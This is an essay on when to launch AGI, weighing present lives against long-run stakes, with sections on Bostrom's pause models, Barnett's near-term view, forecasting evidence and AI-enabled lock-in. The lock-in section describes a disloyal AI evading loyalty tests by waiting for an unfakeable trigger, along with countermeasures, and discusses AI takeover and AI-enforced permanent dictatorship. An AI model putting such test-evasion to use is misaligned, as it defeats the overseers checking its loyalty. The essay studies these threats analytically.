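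In his illustrative scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months of Phase 2, while researchers probe the real system and use it to help with their work. It then falls at 25% a year for another year, at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first sixteen months. At the 5% a year he assumes for Phase 1 in some scenarios, the same reduction would take more than twelve years.

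The best pause is therefore usually short. If AGI is five years away and the risk would be 50% today, the best plan is to pause for about sixteen months once AGI is ready. No pause in Bostrom's main set of scenarios lasts longer than 6.3 years.

If people could also shorten Phase 1, they often should. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the risk is 50% today. In that case, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for sixteen months. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that people should hurry to the point where AGI is possible, then slow down before deploying it.

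This advice relies on two of the model's assumptions: that researchers would learn as much from an AGI built in a rush as from one built after ten years of preparation, and that someone could hold the pause. A company can hurry on its own, but to pause on its own it needs a lead over its rivals, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. That might cover the first and most productive part of Phase 2, but the remaining year would need the rivals' agreement. If the agreement failed, the world would have reached the dangerous point sooner and lost the pause that was supposed to justify hurrying.

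Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. In his model, researchers test it repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone would pass nine times out of ten. Even such weak tests help, because people who see a series of failures know to keep working. In one scenario, testing cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% but adds a year and a half of waiting. In another, it lets people launch two years sooner at slightly higher risk. When the risk is unknown, people should decide in advance what evidence would justify a launch and leave the date open.

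### If medicine gets there first

The case for hurrying is that people are dying. If doctors could slow aging without superintelligence, m₀ would fall and fewer people would die during a delay. In the basic rule, the threshold falls to zero as m₀ approaches m₁, because AGI would no longer extend people's lives.

Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then expose them to five years of ordinary mortality and 45 years at a tenth of it, or less than ten years' worth of today's risk. Most people now alive could expect to survive 50 years of safety research and see the launch that followed.

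The next table uses a more extreme case, in which AGI is ready now and mortality immediately falls to the level of a healthy 20-year-old. It assumes that life after AGI would be twice as good, and that safety progress slows to 5% a year after the first sixteen months.

| Risk when AGI is ready | Best pause, today's mortality, 3% discount | Best pause, aging cured, 3% discount | Best pause, aging cured, 1.5% discount |
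|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

The waits lengthen to decades but not to centuries, because even people who expect to live for 1,400 years don't want to spend too many of those years waiting for a life twice as good.

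One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this kind of medical breakthrough is, although he says it could push the best launch date back considerably. The complaint is fair, because he models safety progress in great detail and this matters about as much. Bostrom replied that progress on aging had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took that as another reason why any pause should come late. He also agreed that if people and civilisation could both somehow become safe, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

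### Who should want to hurry

An average hides large differences between people. Under the rule, with 10% safety progress and 3% discounting, someone so frail that she has a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch at a 42% risk. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that AGI is supposed to provide, so she should accept no risk this year if a longer life were the only benefit. She might accept about 11% if life after AGI would be twice as good.

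Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, the best date for society as a whole also moves earlier.

Bostrom considers one view that would favor a later launch, which is that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. The old would then have less to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the normal lifespan they would otherwise have had. Bostrom suspects that people find this view plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those patients valued extra time highly even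 in poor health, which is good evidence against the idea that years after 70 are worth little.

### What existing people care about

Many readers objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. In a comment on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, Kulveit wrote that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery comparison failed because whether to operate on a real patient depends on that patient's own preferences.

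Bostrom replied that concern for family could lead grandparents to accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but could also lead grandchildren to want an earlier one to save their grandparents. He agreed that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write. He also said that the patient can still use an analysis of the trade-offs to help her decide.

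Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk humanity's survival for a very slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. Habryka accepted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. He seems right, and even a modest concern for the future greatly changes the results.

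Another commenter tested this by re-running Bostrom's basic model, without discounting, for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,000, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. Every wait in the table grew by at least four years. For people willing to give up half their life expectancy, the shortest wait was 28 years.

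This is probably the most useful criticism of the paper because it shows how much the case for launching within a few years depends on complete indifference to future people. Someone with ordinary feelings about humanity's survival would easily accept a wait of a decade or more. But the result gives little support to a wait of 1,000 years, which would deprive people now alive of everything they hoped to gain.

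In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's priorities as well as his assumptions. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says Bostrom has strongly influenced his views on AI, is dismayed that Bostrom published this analysis first and left the one about future generations for later. He thinks the warning that the paper adopts only one perspective lets Bostrom disown its conclusions while others use them to justify a race. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance of living to 1,000.

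Häggström exaggerates a little when he says that an immediate launch at a 95% risk is optimal in some of the models. That is true only when safety work achieves nothing and people don't discount the future. His point about consent is harder to answer. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom's reply to Kulveit, that an analysis can inform whoever ends up deciding, is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may gamble with everyone's life. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even when the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy.

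Other readers listed outcomes that the models leave out. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The long lives might also go only to the rich. If the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else benefited, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. So people now alive have reasons to care who controls superintelligence, whatever they think about distant galaxies.

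### Killing most people to save a few

Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of catastrophe to be read as the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter pointed out that, in the go/no-go model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as good as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should consider the first worse, because the second leaves survivors who could rebuild.

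Bostrom replied that the simple model was never a test of what is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, even when everyone started with the same chance.

These replies only partly succeed. The commenter noted that large risks are also acceptable under the later models. For example, with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, a launch is acceptable at a 32% risk under the basic timing model. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is weaker than it sounds, since somebody has to launch the system. Inequality is a strange reason to prefer the gamble, because if the gamble fails, everyone is equal only in being dead. The objection shows that life expectancy alone is a poor guide to decisions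 that could kill billions, though it doesn't refute the arithmetic.

### Would the launch date ever come?

The same commenter wondered whether Bostrom's model would postpone the launch forever. Suppose people run it today and find they should wait three years. A year later, the average person still has about 40 years to live, because babies have replaced the people who died, so it seems that running the model again would give three years again.

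People who follow the rule won't keep putting off the launch, provided safety work has made progress in the meantime. The rule sets a level of risk at which to launch, and the waiting time is how long the risk takes to fall to that level. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 15%, a 50% risk means a wait of 11.3 years. After a year of 10% progress, the risk is 45% and the wait is 10.3 years. After ten years, the risk is about 17% and 1.3 years remain. New births can keep the average hazard rate steady, but this only keeps the threshold where it was. People might still keep putting off the launch for psychological or political reasons, as Bostrom acknowledges, but that would mean abandoning the rule.

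Suppose the risk falls from 50% to 30% in five years and then safety researchers run out of ideas. Further waiting would not make a launch safer, so s drops to zero and the threshold jumps from 15% to 44%. People who had planned to wait another six years should now launch immediately, at twice the risk they had been willing to accept.

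## The case for judging AI policy by its near-term effects

Bostrom's 2026 models leave out future generations by choice, whereas Barnett leaves them out because he thinks nobody can tell how an AI policy would affect them. In his January 2026 essay, he points out that almost nobody would accept a devastating war because a calculation showed enormous benefits over the next billion years. Even in housing policy, experts disagree about what a measure will do over twenty or thirty years, despite having plenty of data. He says people reject billion-year arguments about war or housing because they know such forecasts are worthless, not because they are callous towards future generations, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. He concludes that AI policy should rest on effects that someone can forecast, which he expects to include faster medical progress and much greater wealth for billions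 of people now alive.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

Barnett would delay AI by a year if that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. But he would not delay it by a decade to cut the risk by one point, because AI-driven medicine might save nearly a billion people who would otherwise die in that decade.

About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, and we count only people now alive, delaying AI by a year breaks even when it reduces the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points.

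Ten points for one year is more than twelve times better than that. One point for ten years is about eight times worse. (At today's death rate a decade brings 620 million deaths, so "nearly a billion" is high, but the verdict is the same.)

Someone could therefore share Barnett's short horizon and still want a pause. If the risk is 5%, a year of safety work that cut it to 4% would be worth the wait. Barnett opposes a pause because he thinks the risk is very low and waiting would hardly reduce it. Both are claims about AI rather than about how far ahead to look.

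The benefits of speed are also forecasts. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Charlie Guthmann pointed out that a new drug would take about seven years or more to win approval even if an AI could invent it instantly, and that many people already ignore the most useful medical advice, such as not smoking. He complained that Barnett can't claim not to know the harms and then take the benefits for granted. If AI would have saved only a quarter of the people who die during a delay, the break-even point falls to 0.2 percentage points a year.

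Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, mostly agreed with Barnett but suggested that predictability depends on how much the world changes rather than how many years pass. If AI makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, the period we can forecast might shrink from decades to years. This is a problem for Barnett, who hopes AI will bring rapid change.

A third reader proposed speeding up specialised biology tools, such as the protein-modelling system AlphaFold, while slowing down general-purpose AI. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on the wider economy. More research spending in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because they also required industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects AIs that can do most jobs to help far more than medical AIs, and he accepts that this usefulness also makes them dangerous.

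### Learning from use

Barnett expects little from a delay because he thinks technologies become safer mainly through use. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because huge numbers of people used them, some things went wrong, and engineers fixed the next version. Long pauses for thought contributed little, in his view, and laboratory tests not much more. He thinks language models have followed the same pattern, getting better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety guidelines, and he sees no evidence that their good behavior is faked.

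This is a good argument against theorising for centuries without deploying anything, but a weaker argument for haste. One commenter noted that if society learns by adapting to a technology as it spreads, faster change makes learning harder. Bostrom also thinks researchers learn most from a finished system, but he concludes that they should pause once they have one.

The comparison with aviation also works only if people survive the failures they learn from. After a plane crash, investigators can recover the wreckage and airlines can repair the rest of the fleet, but nobody could do the same after an AI takeover. Good behavior in today's models, which people can still correct or switch off, is only modest evidence of how an AI would behave once people could no longer do so.

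### If AIs inherit the galaxies

Barnett also replies to people who cite the enormous numbers in *Astronomical Waste*. He argues that Bostrom's reasoning applies to an asteroid that leaves a dead planet behind, whereas an AI that killed everyone would presumably go on running, build a civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxies. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", a disaster for the eight billion people who died but not the loss of all future civilisation. So he weighs those eight billion lives against the lives AI could save, without adding 10²³ future lives to the death toll.

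The argument does not cover every way that AI could cause extinction. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, gave the example of an engineered pathogen that kills everyone while AIs still depend on human-run power plants. The AIs would soon stop running too, leaving nobody to inherit anything.

Where AIs do survive, the argument depends on how good their civilisation would be. Suppose a future under human control has a value of 1 and one under AI control has a value of v. A takeover then loses 1 − v of the long-run value. A commenter named Denkenberger pointed out that this loss is negligible only if v is almost exactly 1. With 10²³ lives at stake, a v just one part in a billion below 1 means a loss equivalent to 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the present population.

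Ignorance about AI civilisation doesn't justify assuming that v averages 1. So we can't conclude that a takeover loses nothing on average by saying that v is as likely to be above 1 as below it. Barnett may well be right that minds don't need biology to matter morally, but conscious AIs could still be miserable, or could fill the galaxies with things that nobody has reason to value. Nesov, who measures the outcome by humanity's share, considers even galaxies full of happy AIs a loss unless people would endorse those AIs as successors.

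Barnett's better answer to Denkenberger was that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it. Prevention would then give humans some extra centuries or millennia of control over Earth, rather than determine how the universe is run. Denkenberger replied that this argument works only if humans are certain to lose control eventually, because even a tiny chance of permanent control would keep the stakes astronomical.

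MacAskill applies the idea of replacement to extinction in general. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation on Earth at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks there is still about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. On these figures, the region stays empty in about a quarter of cases:

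0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If the other species or aliens that replaced us would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears, and if they would be half as good, it is worth only 37.5% less. If they would be more than a third better than humanity, extinction would improve the long-run future. So anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the distant future has to assume that these replacements would not do much better than we would.

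MacAskill uses this to challenge people who think they can influence whether civilisation exists but not how good it is. By their own standard, they can't say that an AI takeover is bad in the long run, because a takeover probably leaves a civilisation in place. If they do think AI civilisation would be worse, they are already forecasting the quality of the distant future, and MacAskill sees no strong reason for them to refuse to compare, say, American with Chinese dominance. Barnett is at least consistent, since he declines to make either judgement.

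### How long an effect lasts

The exchange between Barnett and Denkenberger comes down to how long the effect of preventing a takeover would last. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, offers a way to calculate with this. An act makes a difference for as long as the world would have been in a different state without it. The difference ends when some later event would bring both histories to the same state. A humanity that survived this century might die in a later war, for instance, or a new species might take the place of a humanity that didn't. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is

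e^(−rt)

Added up over all future years, this comes to 1/r years of influence.

Take Barnett's decade of delay for one percentage point, and count future people in full. Suppose that everyone who dies during the delay would otherwise have lived for 1,400 more years, which is generous to the case for speed. The delay then costs

620 million × 1,400 ≈ 870 billion years of life

On the other side, suppose that the population stays at eight billion and that nothing of value follows a takeover. One percentage point less risk is worth

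0.01 × 8 billion × 1/r = 80 million / r years of life

| Yearly chance that a later event ends the difference (r) | Chance it lasts 1,000 years | Total influence | Value of one percentage point, in years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005% | 100 years | 8 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 years | 80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 10,000 years | 800 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 100,000 years | 8,000 billion |

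The decade's delay breaks even if its effect lasts about 11,000 years. Barnett told Denkenberger that any extra period of human control would presumably be extremely brief by astronomical standards, but so is 11,000 years. To reject the delay on these assumptions, he has to make the much stronger claim that the effect would last less than that on average. The break-even time doubles to 22,000 years if an AI civilisation would be half as good as a human one, and it gets shorter if people settle other stars.

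Nobody knows the value of r. Tarsney cites research in which plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. He shows that uncertainty about r favors concern for the far future, because low values of r dominate the average. Someone who is 99% sure that influence fades within a century, but allows a 1% chance that it lasts a million years, should expect it to last about 10,000 years on average.

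Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. By his very cautious estimate, research on preventing extinction might raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. If humanity stays on Earth, the research does more good only if r is below 0.000000012 a year, which means about 80 million years of influence. If humanity spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, r can be as high as 0.000135 a year, or about 7,400 years of influence, because the population at stake keeps growing.

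These thresholds are sensitive to the other guesses. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement, and Earth-bound civilisation came to produce 100 times as much wellbeing as it does now, 170 years of influence would be enough.

Tarsney concludes that the case for putting the far future first holds up, but that on some reasonable views it depends on tiny chances of enormous benefits, which he is uneasy about relying on. He also finds some reason to look thousands or millions of years ahead rather than billions or trillions. That horizon would be far shorter than Nesov's but still much longer than Barnett's.

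### Not knowing which way an act will push

The calculation above assumes that a delay reduces the risk. A more basic worry is that we can't tell whether an act will help or harm the distant future. Tarsney notes that the philosopher G. E. Moore raised this worry in 1903, writing that no reasonable person would guide a choice by forecasts reaching beyond a few centuries.

Philosophers now call this "cluelessness". Even a shopping trip can have enormous consequences, because it may hold up a stranger for a minute and so change which child that stranger later conceives. That child's descendants might include a tyrant. James Lenman argued in 2000 that such effects undermine any attempt to base decisions on the overall good. Greaves answered in 2016 that such effects cancel out in everyday choices, because staying at home is just as likely to lead to a tyrant. The shopper can therefore decide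 by the foreseeable effects of the trip, such as getting groceries.

AI policy differs from shopping because its supporters intend a particular long-run effect. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) argues that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is at least as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer. That seems right for research, but it is less obvious for a delay, which might, for example, give the lead to a less careful developer.

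Greaves and MacAskill also consider people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity by force without ever thinking to promote science. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a choice can be reasonable on the evidence available even if later knowledge would reverse it. This defends the medieval planners' rationality, but it gives no grounds for confidence that their plans would have worked, and Barnett finds that kind of confidence missing.

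Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, adds historical evidence that large events often have little lasting effect. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas. One possible exception is lower social trust in the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade, but researchers dispute some findings of this kind. Even when an event has lasting effects, it may be impossible to tell whether they are good. Rome's destruction of Carthage surely shaped the modern world, but Thorstad doubts that anyone can say even now whether the world is better for it.

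He makes an exception for a NASA-led search for large asteroids, which spent roughly $70 million tracking about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Bombed cities recovered because the rest of the country could rebuild them, but nobody would be left to rebuild after extinction. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $100 spent on the search saved 0.05 lives if humanity never leaves Earth, twice as many as $100 spent on malaria nets. By the same estimate, finding the few remaining giant asteroids would save only 0.00003 lives per $100.

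Greaves and MacAskill put the figure for AI at 100 lives per $100, assuming at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for this. Astronomers can calculate asteroids' orbits, but nobody has a comparable method for AI, so Barnett can accept the asteroid search and still reject the AI estimate.

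### How well long-range forecasts have done

There is little evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of even ten years or more. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined collections of old forecasts and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score. According to Open Philanthropy, writers on both sides of the debate over long-range forecasting had relied on hand-picked examples of prescient or embarrassing forecasts. Tarsney knows of no data set on forecasts more than a century ahead.

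The best test of long-range forecasting so far covers 25 years. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

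The table shows the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The last column shows the score from giving every case the average frequency of change as its probability, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Question | Experts | Non-experts | Average frequency |
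|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked, but they still had some value. Looking 25 years ahead, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that did not. On borders, experts were no more accurate than non-experts.

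The results are encouraging but fragile. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the nuclear results depend on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The nuclear experts also gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years, while the other forecasters gave it 18%. The experts scored better because no nuclear war happened, and a single one would have reversed the ranking.

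More importantly for AI, the forecasters were asked to predict events rather than the effects of policies. Someone in 1997 could have been confident that North Korea would get the bomb without having any idea which sanctions might stop it. Barnett doubts forecasts of policy effects, and the study provides no evidence about those.

### Predicting the outline but not the details

The most promising reply to Barnett is that we can sometimes predict the broad outcome without the details. Guthmann asked what an observer five million years ago, who knew that humans were coming, could have predicted about chimpanzees. He thought the observer might have guessed that humans would become dominant and, with less confidence, that chimpanzee numbers would fall. It would have been harder still to predict whether chimpanzees would die out. Guthmann knew the answers when he chose the questions, which makes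 the predictions look easier than they would have been. Still, a large difference in ability is a better basis for a forecast than most of what historians have to work with.

Greaves and MacAskill describe when this kind of prediction can guide action. There must be at least two possible states of the world that would each last a very long time once they began. One must be better than the other, the world must not yet have settled into either, and something we do now must change the odds of ending up in one rather than the other. Human survival and human extinction fit this description well.

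MacAskill's essay for Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. This is a fair response to people who think that constant change in the past guarantees constant change in the future. But it doesn't answer Barnett, because we could know that history will settle into a lasting state without being able to predict which one.

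The reply therefore holds for a large asteroid, where we know that extinction would last and that deflecting the asteroid would help. The reply also makes it reasonable to expect that AIs far more capable than people would end up in control if they wanted to be. But that forecast may be just as true of AIs that arrive after a delay, so it can support Barnett as easily as his critics. A delay improves the distant future only if it changes what those AIs are like or what they leave to humanity, and some form of lock-in then preserves the change.

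## The case that the next few decades will settle later centuries

Actions this century can matter in a million years only if something preserves their effects. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could do this, because it would let people build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years. Whoever holds power when such institutions become possible might decide how everyone lives long afterwards, so anyone who cares about the distant future would have to act within years.

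MacAskill has developed this view in a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought. Like Nesov, he counts consequences into the very distant future, but he thinks the important decisions may come within decades. If he is right, Barnett can't assume that the effects of preventing an AI takeover would fade like those of most past events.

### What lock-in means

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of the future becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is settlers leaving in different directions and getting too far apart ever to coordinate again. Their societies may keep changing, but a united civilisation is no longer possible.

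The definition uses an imagined observer, because people today might be certain of something and wrong. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict the weather or the DNA of future people. A feature is locked in if the observer would expect few possible outcomes for it.

They worry most about global value lock-in, after which everyone powerful holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others. This narrowing has to last at least millions of years to count as lock-in. A dictator who freezes his current opinions would cause it, but so would a thoughtful society that had reflected so long that it was unlikely to change its mind. They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish between these cases.

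MacAskill considers this the best definition available, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". Readers of his drafts found "lock-in" confusing, and he thinks it makes people underestimate how much they can influence. Suppose either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence, and its system of government then changes many times. Most people wouldn't call that lock-in, but the distant future could still depend on which country became dominant.

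In his Forethought essay on the subject, MacAskill counts an effect only if history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes how good we should expect the future to be. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, accepts that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is shorter. The shorter term won't mislead readers who remember that a locked-in future can still contain plenty of change.

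### Storing a goal without errors

The technical argument starts from AGI that costs no more than human workers. It does not require superintelligence.

An institution that wants to keep a goal for a million years must first record it. Writing is a poor way to do this because it leaves out so much. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a dilemma that new technology has created. An AI, however, could spend years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders, and the institution could then store the AI's entire mind. If scientists learned to copy human brains into computers, the institution could store the founders' minds too.

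Computers can protect such a record by keeping several copies and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of flipping each year, which is far worse than real hardware. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong at the end of the year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With 41 copies, the yearly chance of an error in any given bit falls to about 2 in 10³¹. A record of a quadrillion bits, or 125 terabytes, would then have less than one chance in four million of any error in a billion years. More efficient methods need far less storage.

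The calculation assumes that damage to one copy doesn't make damage to another more likely. A meteor that hit the building would destroy all 41, so the institution would keep copies on different continents and eventually different planets. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy the record.

### Checking later AIs against the original

A perfect record of a goal is useless if the AIs that carry out the goal stop caring about it. They have to keep learning about a changing world, and learning might alter their values. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed in with everything else a person knows, and AI values may turn out the same way. Error correction can't prevent such changes, because an AI's values can change even when the computer running it stores every bit correctly.

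*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that when a hard case comes up, the institution start a fresh copy of the first AI from the stored original, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for a ruling. The institution can also start many copies, give them the arguments in different orders and see whether they agree. MacAskill compares the method to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

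AIs doing routine work would often return to a tested state. An AI that needed long experience, such as an engineer, would work under supervisors who had learned less and so had less opportunity to drift. Testers could also put copies of it through simulated crises to see whether they stayed loyal.

A disloyal AI might get round the tests by waiting for a signal that the testers can't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an AI closely whenever it meets such a signal, and searching its internal computations for hidden intentions. That search would require much better tools than researchers have now, but they think an institution willing to fund such tools could more likely than not develop them.

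A good argument might also persuade every copy that the founders were wrong. An institution that feared this could avoid the argument, forbid philosophy or even stop all technological progress. The three concede that careful moral thinking might lead everyone to similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about some questions could preserve a wide variety of values.

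All of this assumes that people can give an AI a chosen goal, which is the unsolved problem of alignment. A dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because it would need only human-level AIs and could ban competing systems while it worked on a solution. If nobody solves even that version, Finnveden and his colleagues expect misaligned AIs to rule the world.

The alignment knowledge that keeps AIs loyal to humanity could therefore also keep a dictator's AIs loyal to him, so the centuries of safety work that Nesov is willing to wait for might perfect the methods a dictator would need to rule permanently.

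### Removing the old causes of change

History is the obvious evidence against institutions lasting millions of years. In reply, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask what ended or changed past regimes and whether AGI would remove those causes.

| Cause of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government or a single dominant power |
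| Death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AIs that never age, or a cure for human aging |
| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | A power too dominant for any invention to unseat, or a world with nothing important left to invent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AIs in place of soldiers, police and officials |

It is unclear how much the deaths of dictators have mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years if nobody aged. The two claims are compatible if most dictators lose power in other ways before they die of old age. In that case, curing aging alone would extend a typical dictator's rule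 only slightly, but it would greatly extend the rule of one whose army of AIs had already made coups impossible.

Replacing human supporters with AIs seems the most important of these changes. Past rulers needed thousands of people to fight, spy and collect taxes, and those people could refuse. A ruler whose AIs did this work could ignore a general strike.

The rest of the population might still find a way to resist, so the argument also considers assigning an AI to watch each person. The three estimate that hardware with roughly a human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. For eight billion people, that comes to

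8 billion × $10 × 8,760 hours ≈ $700 trillion a year

That is about seven times what the world economy produced in 2022. The price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. At those rates, the bill after one decade would be roughly $2 trillion to $120 trillion, so universal surveillance might be cheap or still unaffordable. The three expect AGI to make computing cheaper and the world much richer. They also doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

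### How long it could last

Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 a century. At that rate, an institution on Earth would probably not last a million years. A civilisation of AIs should do much better, because it could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sunlight, and no biological disease could infect it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption are solid. They are less sure that AIs' goals would stay fixed, because they can't rule out every source of drift, although they know of no convincing objection. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology if these threatened its values.

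To last for billions or trillions of years, a stable society would have to leave Earth and survive whatever it met. Setting aside the danger of aliens, the three think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they think the arguments justify a probability of at least 20%.

In the version they trust most, a society stagnates on Earth to protect its values. Even if humans ran that society, it would leave humanity with almost none of the cosmic endowment.

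### Immortal rulers and obedient heirs

MacAskill also describes ways values could last without an institution built to preserve them. He suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, the copies could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. The regime might then have lasted indefinitely unless outsiders destroyed it.

Rulers who didn't want to live forever could design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator wouldn't need secret police if he knew his subjects would never want to rebel. Even without a dictator, one generation could pass on its moral mistakes by making sure the next one agreed with it. Some people think science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If morality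 advances the same way, designing our successors could end moral progress.

People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot could remove his ability to doubt, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it permanent. Others might make similar changes under social pressure. These changes would be hard to undo because someone who wants to remain devout or loyal has no reason to reverse them.

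Governments could bind themselves in a similar way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, describes countries using AI to make irrevocable threats, such as a promise to retaliate for an attack even if retaliation also hurts them. Two countries could also program their armies and police to enforce a treaty forever.

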